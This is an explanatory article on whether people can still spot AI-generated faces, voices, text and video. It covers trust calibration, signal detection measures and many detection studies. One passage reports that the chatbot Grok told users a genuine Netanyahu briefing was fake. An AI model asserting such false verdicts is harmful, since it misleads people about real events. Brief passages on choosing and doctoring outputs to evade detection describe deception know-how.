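# How people's trust changes when AI-generated faces, voices and text no longer give themselves away

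## What trust calibration means and how spotting AI output is measured

Software can now produce portraits, voices and prose that people often have trouble telling from photographs, recordings and human writing. For some years, flaws such as six-fingered hands, flat speech and stilted phrasing gave this output away. As the flaws disappear, psychologists and computer scientists have been measuring whether people can still spot AI output, how sure they feel, and how far they act on what they see and hear. Trust calibration, which concerns the last of these, is the match between how far a person relies on something and how reliable it is.

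On the morning of 14 May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man told her that he had her daughter, and then she heard her daughter's voice, crying and apologising. Del Mastro (2026) wrote "IT WAS HER VOICE" in *The Worst Day of My Life*, her testimony for a Senate Aging Committee hearing on fraud against older people, *The AI Deception Machine* (2026). The caller kept her on the line for five and a half hours, and she and her husband sent $5,400 in four payments. About four hours in, she heard the voice again, sadly saying that it was sorry and loved her. Del Mastro rang her daughter only after the man said he had released her, and her daughter answered from work.

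Software probably produced the voice, but this is only an inference. Leib (2026) described the use of AI as "suspected" in *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*, and Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, reported in October that the police were still investigating. If the voice was a good clone, the mother may have had no way to tell from the sound. It is then more useful to ask how much a familiar voice should count as evidence of who is speaking, once software can copy it, than to ask whether she should have caught the fake.

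### Trust, reliance and confidence

Engineers faced a similar question about automation long before voice cloning. Pilots trusted an autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours. Operators in some paper mills did the opposite and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, explained such cases with one account. They treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Beliefs shape this attitude, which shapes an intention to rely on the person or machine, and the intention leads to reliance, a behaviour, if circumstances allow. Because these links can break, a parent might half doubt the voice on the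 phone and pay anyway, fearing the consequences if the call is real.

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the trusted thing can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. They also define resolution, which is how closely differences in trust follow differences in capability. Someone who trusts every voice on the phone to the same moderate degree has poor resolution, even if their average level of trust is about right. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. Trust with low specificity in time reflects only long-term experience, so it lags when capability changes quickly.

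Lee and See were writing about machines that work on a person's behalf, and a cloned voice does not do that. Their idea still applies if we treat the person as trusting a piece of evidence, in this case the step from "this sounds like my daughter" to "this is my daughter". That step was close to safe for most of Del Mastro's life. Cheap voice cloning made it less safe, but she had not learned this from her own experience. The practical test of calibration looks at reliance, such as a wire transfer, because reliance is easier to observe than an attitude.

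Perceived trustworthiness, by contrast, is how trustworthy a face, voice or system seems to the people rating it, and it can change with features that have little to do with reliability. Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, surveyed people at a German university that offered its own chatbot, a bought-in model with changes mostly to the interface. The 116 respondents who used both that chatbot and ChatGPT reported trusting the university's version more and noticing fewer false statements in it. The researchers suspect that the university's logo and colours signalled quality, but their survey was not an experiment and could not isolate the cause.

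Confidence calibration is how closely people's confidence in judging whether something is AI-generated matches how often they are right. If a person feels 90% sure about each of a hundred faces, about ninety of those judgments should be right. Accuracy is the share of right answers, and a person can be well calibrated without being accurate. For example, someone who guesses at random between "AI" and "human" and always reports being 50% sure is perfectly calibrated but has no skill at telling the two apart.

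People can also calibrate their trust well without being able to spot AI output. A parent who cannot tell a cloned voice from her child's can still rely on the voice only as much as it deserves, which may be hardly at all for a request to wire money. Her trust is better calibrated than that of a listener who catches most clones but sends money whenever nothing sounds wrong.

### Authentic and true

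Spotting AI output means working out where an item came from. An item is authentic if it has the origin it appears to have, meaning that a camera recorded the scene or the named person spoke or wrote the words. Whether the item leads anyone to a false belief is a separate question.

*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) notes that AI portraits now circulate as profile pictures. A translator who dislikes being photographed might use an AI portrait that resembles her, above her real name and qualifications. The picture is not authentic, but a client who relied on the profile would come to no harm. A viewer who correctly spotted the artificial face would be wrong to conclude that the translator is a fraud.

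If a genuine ten-year-old photograph of a flooded street had a caption dating it to yesterday, every test for AI would correctly classify it as real, but readers would still be misled about when the flood happened.

Text raises the same problem. Chatbots produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, but people write falsehoods too, and an AI-written paragraph can be entirely accurate. Origin matters more when more of the claim depends on it. In the Martinez call, nearly the whole claim depended on origin, because the caller offered no other evidence that he was holding anyone's daughter.

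Four kinds of system produce most of the material in the research. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, pairs a neural network that produces images with one that is trained to distinguish them from photographs. Training adjusts the first network until the second performs badly. This removes the signs the second network detects, which may not be the signs a person would notice. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until a picture remains, usually guided by a written description.

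A voice clone is synthetic speech based on recordings of one person, which lets software speak any text in that person's voice. Arshad cites tests by McAfee, a security software company, in which three seconds of speech were enough to produce a clone with an 85% match to the original. A language model generates text in small pieces, choosing each based on patterns learned from a very large body of writing.

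### Sensitivity and response bias

In most experiments on spotting AI, people see a series of real and artificial items and judge which each one is. The obvious score, the percentage correct, mixes their ability to tell real from artificial with any tendency to favor one answer. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, measures the two separately.

According to the theory, each face gives the viewer an impression of artificiality, stronger for some faces than others. If the viewer has any skill, AI faces give stronger impressions on average than real ones, but the two ranges overlap. The viewer sets a threshold and answers "AI" whenever the impression exceeds it. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Response bias is a tendency to favor one answer regardless of the item, and it depends on where the threshold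 is.

Two rates are enough to estimate a viewer's sensitivity (d′) and bias (c). The hit rate is the share of AI faces the viewer calls "AI", and the false-alarm rate is the share of real faces the viewer calls "AI". The function z converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. As Wixted (2026) explains in *Signal Detection Theory*, d′ is z of the hit rate minus z of the false-alarm rate. The usual measure of bias, c, is the average of these two z-values with the sign reversed. A c of zero means no bias, and a negative c means a bias toward answering "AI".

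Take two invented viewers, each of whom judges 100 AI faces and 100 real ones.

| | First viewer | Second viewer |
|---|---|---|
| AI faces called "AI" | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Real faces called "AI" | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Correct answers | 50 + 80 = 130 of 200 (65%) | 80 + 50 = 130 of 200 (65%) |
| d′ | 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84 | 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 |
| c | −(0 − 0.84) / 2 = +0.42 | −(0.84 + 0) / 2 = −0.42 |

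Both viewers score 65% and separate AI faces from real ones equally well. But the first accepts half of the AI faces as real, while the second distrusts half of the real people. Which viewer is better off depends on how much harm each mistake does and how common fakes are in that setting.

The percentages agree here because the two biases mirror each other, but they often differ. Wixted describes two people in a face-memory test, one with a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%, the other with rates of 98% and 50%. They score 84% and 74% correct, so a researcher who looked only at those scores would call the second person's memory worse, even though both have a d′ of about 2.

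The distinction matters in practice. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared human viewers with AI models on the same task. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of the AI portraits, against 84.7% for people, but it also called more than two thirds of the real photographs "AI", while people got 85.7% of them right. Those rates work out to a d′ of roughly 1.3 for the model and 2.1 for the people, who showed almost no bias.

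A lesson on fakes could also raise the hit rate simply by making people more suspicious. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), d′ rose by 0.36 after the lesson, while c moved by only −0.12, a shift small enough to be chance. The analysts therefore seem to have become better at telling fakes from real material.

A test can measure how well people tell real items from AI-generated ones only if it includes both. *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment that used only authentic photographs, and most participants still labelled many of them fake. This is good evidence of false alarms, but it cannot show how well the same people would have separated real faces from artificial ones.

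According to Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, d′ is unaffected by response bias only if viewers' impressions of real and fake items follow normal curves of the same width, and they consider the equal widths especially doubtful. A test that asks for graded ratings can check this, but a yes-or-no test cannot. The formula also fails when a viewer catches every fake, because z of 100% is infinite. Researchers commonly fix this by counting half a miss.

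A d′ of zero means guessing. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute values below zero to sampling error or to people mixing up the two responses. With AI faces, negative values can also come from hyperrealism, in which viewers judge AI faces to be human more often than they do real faces. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* cites work that found this for some AI faces, especially White ones. These viewers are systematically misled and would score higher if they reversed every answer.

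Some experiments avoid the threshold by showing an AI face and a real face side by side and asking which is which. Percentage correct is then a fair measure, but it can't be compared directly with scores from single-face tests. Under the standard assumptions, either of the invented viewers above would pick the AI face correctly in about 72% of pairs, against 65% correct when judging one face at a time. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies and found the results hard to compare because the studies used different measures. Outside the laboratory, people usually have no genuine face or voice to compare with a profile picture or phone call.

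### Cue validity and cue use

A low d′ does not show why a person fails to spot AI output. The output may contain no useful cues, or the person may ignore the cues it does contain. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which grew out of an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider, separates these two causes. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes the cues as lying, like a lens, between a fact the person cannot observe directly and the person's judgment. Each cue has one link to the fact and another to the judgment.

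The strength of the first link is cue validity (Brunswik's term was "ecological validity"). For AI output, this is how well a feature actually separates artificial items from real ones. The strength of the second link is cue use, or how heavily people rely on the feature when they judge. A tell is a feature people can perceive that is more or less common in AI output than in human-made or recorded material.

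In an early use of the lens model in 1955, Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between their estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47. Hammond also had the correlation of each factor with the IQ scores and with the clinicians' estimates, so he could look for the source of error both in how well the factors predicted IQ and in how the clinicians used them.

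The model explains how a person can get worse at spotting AI faces without changing how she judges them. Suppose a smeared background appears in 60 of 100 AI portraits and in 30 of 100 photographs, and a viewer answers "AI" whenever she sees one. Her d′ is 0.78. If a new generator reduces the AI figure to 30, her d′ falls to zero. If the next one reduces it to 15, her d′ is −0.51, and she now answers "AI" more often for photographs than for AI portraits. Her use of the cue stayed constant while its validity fell to zero and then became negative. Training could help her if some other valid cue remained, but otherwise it could only change her bias.

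In principle people can adjust. Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder (2025), in *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, point out that people do best when they weight each cue by how well it predicts. In their experiment, about 900 people repeatedly chose among three priced shapes to earn money. A cue, such as a pre-selected option, marked the best choice more often for some participants than for others. People followed the cue roughly in proportion to how well it had predicted the best choice. They also saw every option's payoff after each choice.

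Someone scrolling past an artificial portrait gets no such feedback, and habits formed on older generators can persist for a long time. UNSW Sydney (2026) reported that most people in its research were overconfident about spotting AI faces and relied on visual cues that no longer apply. The British Psychological Society's *AI faces seem realer than real* describes an experiment in which viewers also chose cues poorly. They relied on how memorable and familiar a face seemed, which did not help them, and neglected its symmetry, which would have.

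## The signs people look and listen for

People pick up most of their cues for spotting AI output from news stories, online guides and posts about particular generators. Many of these cues worked on the generators that inspired them, but both AI output and real material have changed since then.

### Images

The usual advice for spotting AI-generated pictures was to count the fingers and check the teeth, the ears and whether the earrings matched. Smeared backgrounds and waxy skin were also suspicious. Hands, at least, did once help separate AI images from photographs. The classifier in *Seeing Through the Facade* sorted photographs from the output of two early image generators, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, and hands and buildings were among the objects that helped it.

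Software may notice things that people miss. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, tested people instead. Between February and August 2024, 50,444 visitors to a public website judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, and the site gave the right answer after each one. The main part of the experiment used 149 photographs and 450 images from the generators Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The researchers had made more than 3,000 images and kept those that did not look artificial at first glance. They sort the flaws into five classes:

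- Anatomical: extra or missing fingers, badly formed teeth, an overlong neck, or bodies that merge in a group.
- Stylistic: waxy or glossy skin, very soft hair, the look of a film still, or edges that seem cut from another picture.
- Functional: objects that could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that melts into a jacket, and garbled lettering.
- Physical: shadows that point in different directions, or a reflection that does not match the person at the mirror.
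- Sociocultural: scenes that custom or history makes unlikely, such as swimsuits at a funeral.

Viewers labelled 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs correctly, a d′ of about 1.35. These figures exclude 72 pictures that more than 90% of viewers got right, 68 of them AI-generated, so the full set was easier. Among people who judged at least ten pictures, 34% got nine or more of the first ten right, compared with about 1% expected from guessing. In 2024, many AI images still contained something people could detect, even after the researchers had removed the obvious failures.

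Kamali and colleagues conclude that complex scenes are easier to catch because a generator has more to get wrong, but their averages only partly support this. Viewers caught 72.7% of AI portraits, 77.2% of full-length figures and 76.2% of posed groups, but only 73.4% of candid groups, which were the most complex scenes. The difference is clearer among the most convincing images, where 16% of the portraits were in the hardest tenth, compared with 3% of the posed groups. A portrait usually shows one person in a simple pose against a blurred background, so there is less to check. Real portraits were also the hardest photographs to recognise as real, at 71.1%.

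People identified AI images more accurately when they had longer to look. After the first five pictures, the site randomly limited viewing time. People caught 72% of AI images in one second, 77% in five and 82% in twenty. The share of AI images on which they did no better than chance fell from 43% at one second to 17% at twenty. On real photographs, accuracy stopped improving at about 77% after five seconds. This makes sense if people are searching for flaws, because with more time they can find one, but they can never prove that there is none.

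The researchers also marked the flaws in 218 images that fewer than 80% of viewers had judged correctly. Functional errors were the most common, appearing in 58.7% of these images, followed by anatomical errors (51.4%) and stylistic ones (39.0%). But when viewers explained why they thought an image was AI-generated, 61% of their comments mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned function. People seem to check bodies first and overlook functional errors. The comparison is loose because viewers could also comment on easy images, and a language model sorted the comments. Still, accuracy on images with functional errors rose by 18 points between one second and unlimited viewing, compared with 11 points for the other two classes, which fits the idea that people notice functional errors late.

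All of this concerns generators from 2024. For Digital Trends' *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers*, a reporter tried three current tools from Meta, Google and OpenAI, expecting plastic faces and mangled hands. The results were mostly competent, though many looked as glossy as product advertisements. TechRadar found garbled words on a menu in an image from Google's Gemini. Both are journalists' trials on a few pictures, and neither gives an error rate. They suggest that hands and waxy skin have lost most of their value as signs, while odd lettering and excessive polish still turn up. Teeth, ears and earrings have probably become less useful too, but the evidence on them is thinner.

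In March 2026, looking for visual errors helped identify one fake video but led people to doubt a genuine one. During the Iran war, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. On 11 March an X account posted a clip of a man who looked like him lying on rubble. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, points out that two workers in the clip seem to merge and another vanishes, which are signs of AI. The next day Netanyahu gave a genuine televised briefing, and people shared a frame in which his hand seemed to have six fingers. Thompson (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand*, explains that the extra finger was a shadow on his palm. According to the fact-checking site BOOM, Grok, the chatbot built into X, also told users that the footage was fake and called the six fingers "a classic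 AI artifact". Netanyahu then posted a video from a café in which he held up five fingers on each hand. Some viewers then pointed to other supposed signs of AI, such as coffee that they thought should have spilled.

### Speech

The familiar signs of an AI-generated voice are flat intonation, a robotic tone, and a lack of breaths and hesitations. Early synthetic speech was often fairly easy to recognize by ear because it had unnatural rhythm and melody, a robotic timbre and breaks between sounds, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). The best current systems often sound natural to untrained listeners.

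Breathing lasted longer as a sign of a real voice. *Every Breath You Don't Take* (2024) tested whether cloned voices of the time contained too few breaths, and whether software could detect them by that shortage. Listeners in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) still treated well-timed breaths, pauses, stutters and filler words as signs of a real speaker, although modern speech synthesis can reproduce the breaths.

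Listeners still detect fakes from some speech systems much more easily than fakes from others. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) had people play an online listening game with clips from 138 systems. Players caught 75.4% of the fakes from an older design known as sequence-to-sequence, but only 65.9% from systems that generate speech the way a language model generates text, and 61.3% from commercial services. They also caught 76.8% of the fakes from flow-matching systems, some of which are recent, so age does not fully explain the differences.

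Listeners may also hear differences between real and synthetic speech without connecting them to AI. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings they suspected were synthetic. The participants did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech, yet they rated real and synthetic speech differently on qualities such as how mechanical, expressive or clear it sounded.

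### Text

Readers disagree about what some signs mean. Some take a grammatical mistake as a sign that a machine wrote the text, and others as a sign that a person did. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) identified which signs readers used and which of those actually indicated who wrote the text. Their AI texts came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predate ChatGPT, so their list of cues is out of date.

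In the three main experiments, 4,000 people read short self-descriptions of the kind found in Airbnb host, dating and freelancer profiles. Half came from real websites and half from language models that the researchers had trained further on such profiles. Readers identified the source correctly only 50% to 52% of the time, and they did no better when they were paid for accuracy or told the right answer after each text. But their answers agreed with one another more often than random guesses would, so they must have shared some rules that did not work.

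When readers explained a judgment, 40% of their answers concerned content, 28% grammar and 24% tone. They took family stories, life experience, warmth and the word "I" as signs of a human writer, and an impersonal or monotonous style as a sign of AI. Since people often misreport their own reasons, Jakesch and colleagues also measured features of the texts. They fitted one statistical model to readers' judgments and another to the texts' actual sources. In the table of selected results, a figure above 1 means that the feature was associated with AI, and a figure below 1 with humans.

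| Feature | Readers' answers (odds ratio) | True source (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Nonsense | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 |

Readers were right to suspect repetition and nonsense but gave them too little weight. They associated grammatical problems, long words, rare word pairs and contractions with the wrong kind of author. First-person pronouns and family words, which they took as signs of a human writer, were about equally common in human and AI text, as one would expect from models trained on thousands of profiles in which people mention their spouses and children.

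Like Erscoi and Kinnunen's listeners, readers noticed more when they were asked about quality than when they were asked about AI. A separate group of 1,300 people labelled the same texts as nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without being asked to guess the source. A simple rule that classified a text as AI-generated if at least one in three of these people found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for readers who judged the source directly.

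Later work has not produced a reliable new list of signs. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which readers cited good grammar and fluency as evidence of both human and AI writing, expressions of uncertainty were an unreliable sign, and specific detail sometimes led to wrong answers. Readers in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) could not tell AI news text from human writing for any of six model families. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* that frequent chatbot users can do far better, partly by recognising particular words.

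Overused words are the best documented sign of AI-generated text. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overused in scientific writing and that had also become much more common in published abstracts. Readers had apparently noticed, since participants in a small exploratory experiment grew wary of abstracts that opened with "delve". The overused words change over time, however. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models from several companies write titles for 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Newer models used "via" and "beyond" heavily, and both words have been spreading in real titles since 2025. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) tracked AI-associated words in the full text of papers and found that "underscore" was the most prominent, perhaps because it passes as ordinary academic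 prose.

Such words are much better evidence of AI use in a large body of writing than in one document. Geng and colleagues estimate AI use by comparing a word's current frequency with its trend before ChatGPT. In the simplest version of their method, if a model uses a word three times as often as people do, and the word is now 1.5 times as common as its trend predicts, then the share s of the text that comes from the model satisfies (1 − s) + 3s = 1.5. This makes s 25%, but the calculation doesn't identify which parts of the text the model wrote.

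The em dash, or long dash, has the same limitation. It became much more common in medical preprints as chatbots spread, but *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) calls it "a population-level marker, not a per-paper detector". Only about 20% of the 2025 preprints contained one. Its usefulness as a sign also depends on the model. In tests of twelve models for *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), Llama used no em dashes, while GPT-4.1 produced about seven per thousand words in long texts even when told to avoid them.

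### Why tells disappear

The most obvious reason these signs disappear is that generators improve. Once people complain about a flaw, developers know what to fix. Models differ in their use of em dashes, which suggests that some habits depend on training choices. Geng and colleagues found that newer models have largely dropped "delve" and "intricate".

Users also remove flaws by throwing bad outputs away. Suppose a generator spoils the hands in 60% of its pictures, and each user makes five pictures and posts one, choosing one with good hands if possible. The flaw will then appear in only about 8% of posted pictures (0.6⁵, the chance that all five are spoiled), even though the generator hasn't improved.

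Kamali and colleagues measured this effect in the second phase of their experiment by running the prompts for 39 of their chosen AI images at least 11 more times each and keeping every result. The chosen images had fooled more viewers than 84% of the 482 new ones. The gap was widest, at 31 points, for images that only 30% to 50% of viewers had caught. Some of this difference is expected, since an image chosen for fooling people will usually beat a fresh attempt. The researchers were also not unusually good at picking convincing fakes. For 21 of the 39 prompts, the best new image fooled at least as many viewers as their original pick, so anyone may be able to get a convincing fake in about a dozen attempts.

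Writers can also remove words that suggest AI use. The use of "delve" in paper abstracts began to fall soon after people pointed it out as a sign of ChatGPT in early 2024, while the use of "significant", which ChatGPT also produces often but fewer people notice, kept rising. Geng and Trotta (2025) infer in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that some authors were choosing among AI outputs or editing them.

Users can also add imperfections on purpose. Kamali and colleagues asked for film grain and a Kodak look in some of their prompts, and used add-on models to give faces wrinkles and pictures the depth of field of an iPhone photo. For the scam calls in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) typed "uh" and "um" into the script. Some generators now produce such effects on their own. In a column for *The Verge*, Allison Johnson (2025) wrote that Google's Nano Banana Pro often imitated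 the contrast, exposure and heavy sharpening of a phone camera.

Signs of AI also become less reliable when real photos and speech share them. Many real portraits are now retouched, which makes smooth skin a weaker sign of AI, and people have started to talk like chatbots. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied unscripted podcasts, where speakers aren't reading out text a chatbot wrote. They used other words with a similar history to forecast how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the forecast 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release.

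In one experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, they described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

Use of "delve" in the same podcasts has since fallen to 15% below the forecast, as newer models arrived and the word became widely known as a sign of AI. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" are still used more than forecast. A listener who treats "meticulous" as a sign of AI will now suspect more people who chose the word themselves.

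### When a tell reverses

A tell can vanish, as the smeared backgrounds did in the earlier example, or it can reverse, so that people who rely on it do worse than guessing. A generator that learns to imitate human examples closely will tend to make tells vanish. A person who picks outputs for how human they seem can make tells reverse, because they have no reason to stop once the outputs match human examples.

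For three further experiments, Jakesch and colleagues generated a large number of AI profiles and used software trained on the earlier readers' answers to select the 20% most likely to pass as human, without rewriting any. New readers judged 51.7% of the real profiles, 51.6% of the ordinary AI profiles and 65.7% of the selected ones to be human-written. If every other answer, including "not sure", counts as "AI", d′ is about zero for the ordinary AI profiles and about −0.36 for the selected ones. The selected profiles seemed "more human than human" because they had the features that readers wrongly trusted.

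Reversing one's answers is a poor remedy, because the same sign can suggest a human in one setting and AI in another. Jakesch's readers often cited specific detail as a sign of human writing. But in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of paid online surveys, participants flagged for AI use by the researchers' detection checks gave more detailed and polished answers than the rest, perhaps because people paid to fill in a survey have little reason to write much. A careful person who writes a long, tidy survey answer is therefore now more likely to be suspected of using AI. Two human raters mostly agreed with the checks, and 80% of the participants they suspected had also been flagged. But they accepted 11 flagged participants as genuine and suspected 6 whom the checks had cleared. Some of these disagreements may be the checks' mistakes, since the checks are not proof either.

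## How often people recognise AI-generated faces, images and video

As image generators have improved, people have become worse at recognising their output. US adults identified images from early versions of Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 about 54% of the time, according to Das's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*.

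The title also describes 54% as "close to chance", which is harder to establish. If 54% is the share of AI images that people recognised, it is a hit rate, and guessing produces a hit rate equal to the false-alarm rate. With a 54% hit rate, viewers who also called 46% of real photographs "AI" would have a d′ of only 0.20, while viewers who called 20% of them "AI" would have a d′ of 0.94. The decline is easier to establish, because if people judged the older and newer images against the same photographs, the fall from 71% to 54% means that d′ dropped by about 0.45, whatever their false-alarm rate was.

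Smaller tests fit the same pattern. The University of Waterloo's *Can you tell AI-generated people from real ones?* reports a 61% success rate in a test that used pictures of people generated by Stable Diffusion and DALL-E. The researchers had expected 85%. In September 2025 the market research firm Conjointly showed 301 US adults six photographs and six images from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The respondents correctly identified 52% of the AI images and 49% of the photographs, according to Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* Twelve pictures are too few to conclude much about a generator, but these respondents seem to have been guessing.

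### Faces and other still images

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, found almost the same average accuracy but reached opposite conclusions about whether people do better than chance. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces, with 51 experiments and 13,197 participants. People were right 56.1% of the time, which the researchers conclude is above chance. *As good as chance*, based on literature searches from 2024, covers images, video, audio and text in 56 papers with 86,155 participants. It reports an average of 55.54% and concludes that people perform at chance.

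The second conclusion rests on an estimate with a wide margin of error. The interval around 55.54% runs from 48.87% to 62.10%. It includes 50%, so the result doesn't rule out guessing, but it also includes figures that would show a modest real ability, so it falls well short of showing that people guess. The separate intervals for images and video also include 50%. The average was 53.16% for images (42.12% to 64.64%) and 57.31% for video (47.80% to 66.57%).

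*As good as chance* also reports that people have a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake, which would be worse than guessing. The figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.64 (0.64 / 1.64 = 0.39). But an odds ratio compares two sets of odds, and this conversion gives a detection rate only if the second set is even, so the 39% is hard to interpret. An odds ratio below 1 may just mean that people did worse on fakes than on real items, which Stockner and colleagues also found for faces. We would expect this if people lean toward answering "real".

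Neither average is much use for judging a particular generator. Stockner and colleagues found large differences between studies, and accuracy varied with the year of publication, the type of fake and the way people had to respond. Accuracy reached 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection.

Microsoft ran an online quiz, "Real or Not", which Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025). More than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments and were right 62% of the time. They did slightly better with pictures of people (65%) than with landscapes (59%), according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images*. Some of the hardest images were real photographs with unusual lighting.

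In the quiz, people failed to recognise 55% of the images made by GANs, a higher error rate than for any other type of generator, even though GANs are older than diffusion models. The researchers warn against ranking generators by these errors, because they mixed easy and hard images in different proportions for each one. They expect people would now do worse than 62%.

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, set a harder test. He took photographs of men and women from a large public dataset, leaving out obvious celebrities, and used their captions as prompts for Midjourney v7. He ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. Visitors to his website then judged 20 images at a time from a set of 120. Over 233 sessions, 165 users were right 53.8% of the time (55.8% on photographs and 51.8% on AI images), a d′ of about 0.19. Many users came through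 Pavão's personal and professional contacts, so they probably knew more about AI than most people.

Some of the best-known results come from older face generators. Nightingale and Farid's often quoted 48.2% accuracy was for faces from StyleGAN2, a GAN, and Gray and colleagues used its successor, StyleGAN3, in a 2025 experiment on training people to spot AI faces. These systems are known for cropped portraits of a single centred head, with no hands, lettering or second person to render incorrectly. The results are good evidence that people can fail to recognise an artificial profile picture, but they don't establish how people would do with a street scene or a group from a current generator, which may lack the flaws typical of a GAN.

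### Video

Video gives viewers movement to check as well as appearance, and in the best recent experiment people did somewhat better with it than with Pavão's portraits. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 US adults in November 2025 with clips from OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. The clips showed ordinary scenes on health, environmental and entertainment topics. The researchers matched each AI clip with real footage of the same topic, making 21 pairs. Each participant watched 18 silent, looping clips, half of them AI-generated, and never saw both clips from a pair.

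Participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly, identifying 61.5% of the AI clips and 63.5% of the real ones. Their average d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was 0.66, and they showed almost no bias towards either answer. Their accuracy depends partly on the choice of clips, since the researchers picked the final 42 from 58 candidates after a pilot test that measured how difficult each one was.

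An average over several generators can hide large differences between them. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips, all silent. Five designers had made the AI clips using three methods and kept their best attempts. Overall accuracy was 60%, close to Xue and colleagues' result, but viewers recognised 79% of the clips that the model LTX Video had animated from a still image as AI-generated. They recognised only 49% of those in which Wan VACE had extended real footage beyond its original frame, and 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description.

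Viewers called 43% of the Veo 3 clips "AI", compared with 36% of the real clips, so they did slightly better than guessing (d′ of about 0.18). Sarfraz and colleagues see a general bias toward assuming that clips are synthetic, but their averages suggest a slight lean the other way. People answered "AI" for about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones, which is less than half the time overall. The exception was real footage of natural environments, which viewers called "AI" about half the time.

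The comparison between methods is less reliable than the overall result, because each method used a different model and had only six clips, two for each of three themes. Viewers recognised 61% of the extended nature clips but only 32% of the extended historical ones, and one unusual clip could account for much of that gap.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a more worrying case, news footage of emergencies, in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* They took 1,830 real clips of events such as wars and disasters and gave the first frame of each, with a written prompt, to nine video generators. A person spreading false news could do the same with one genuine picture. Reviewers could label a clip real, generated or uncertain, and they correctly judged 71.9% of the real clips and 60.3% of the generated ones.

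The reviewers recognised 68.6% of the clips from generators with public code or weights as AI-generated, but only 52.9% of those from closed commercial generators. Among the commercial systems, they recognised 45.1% of the clips from Kling and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. All five reviewers labelled 633 generated clips as real.

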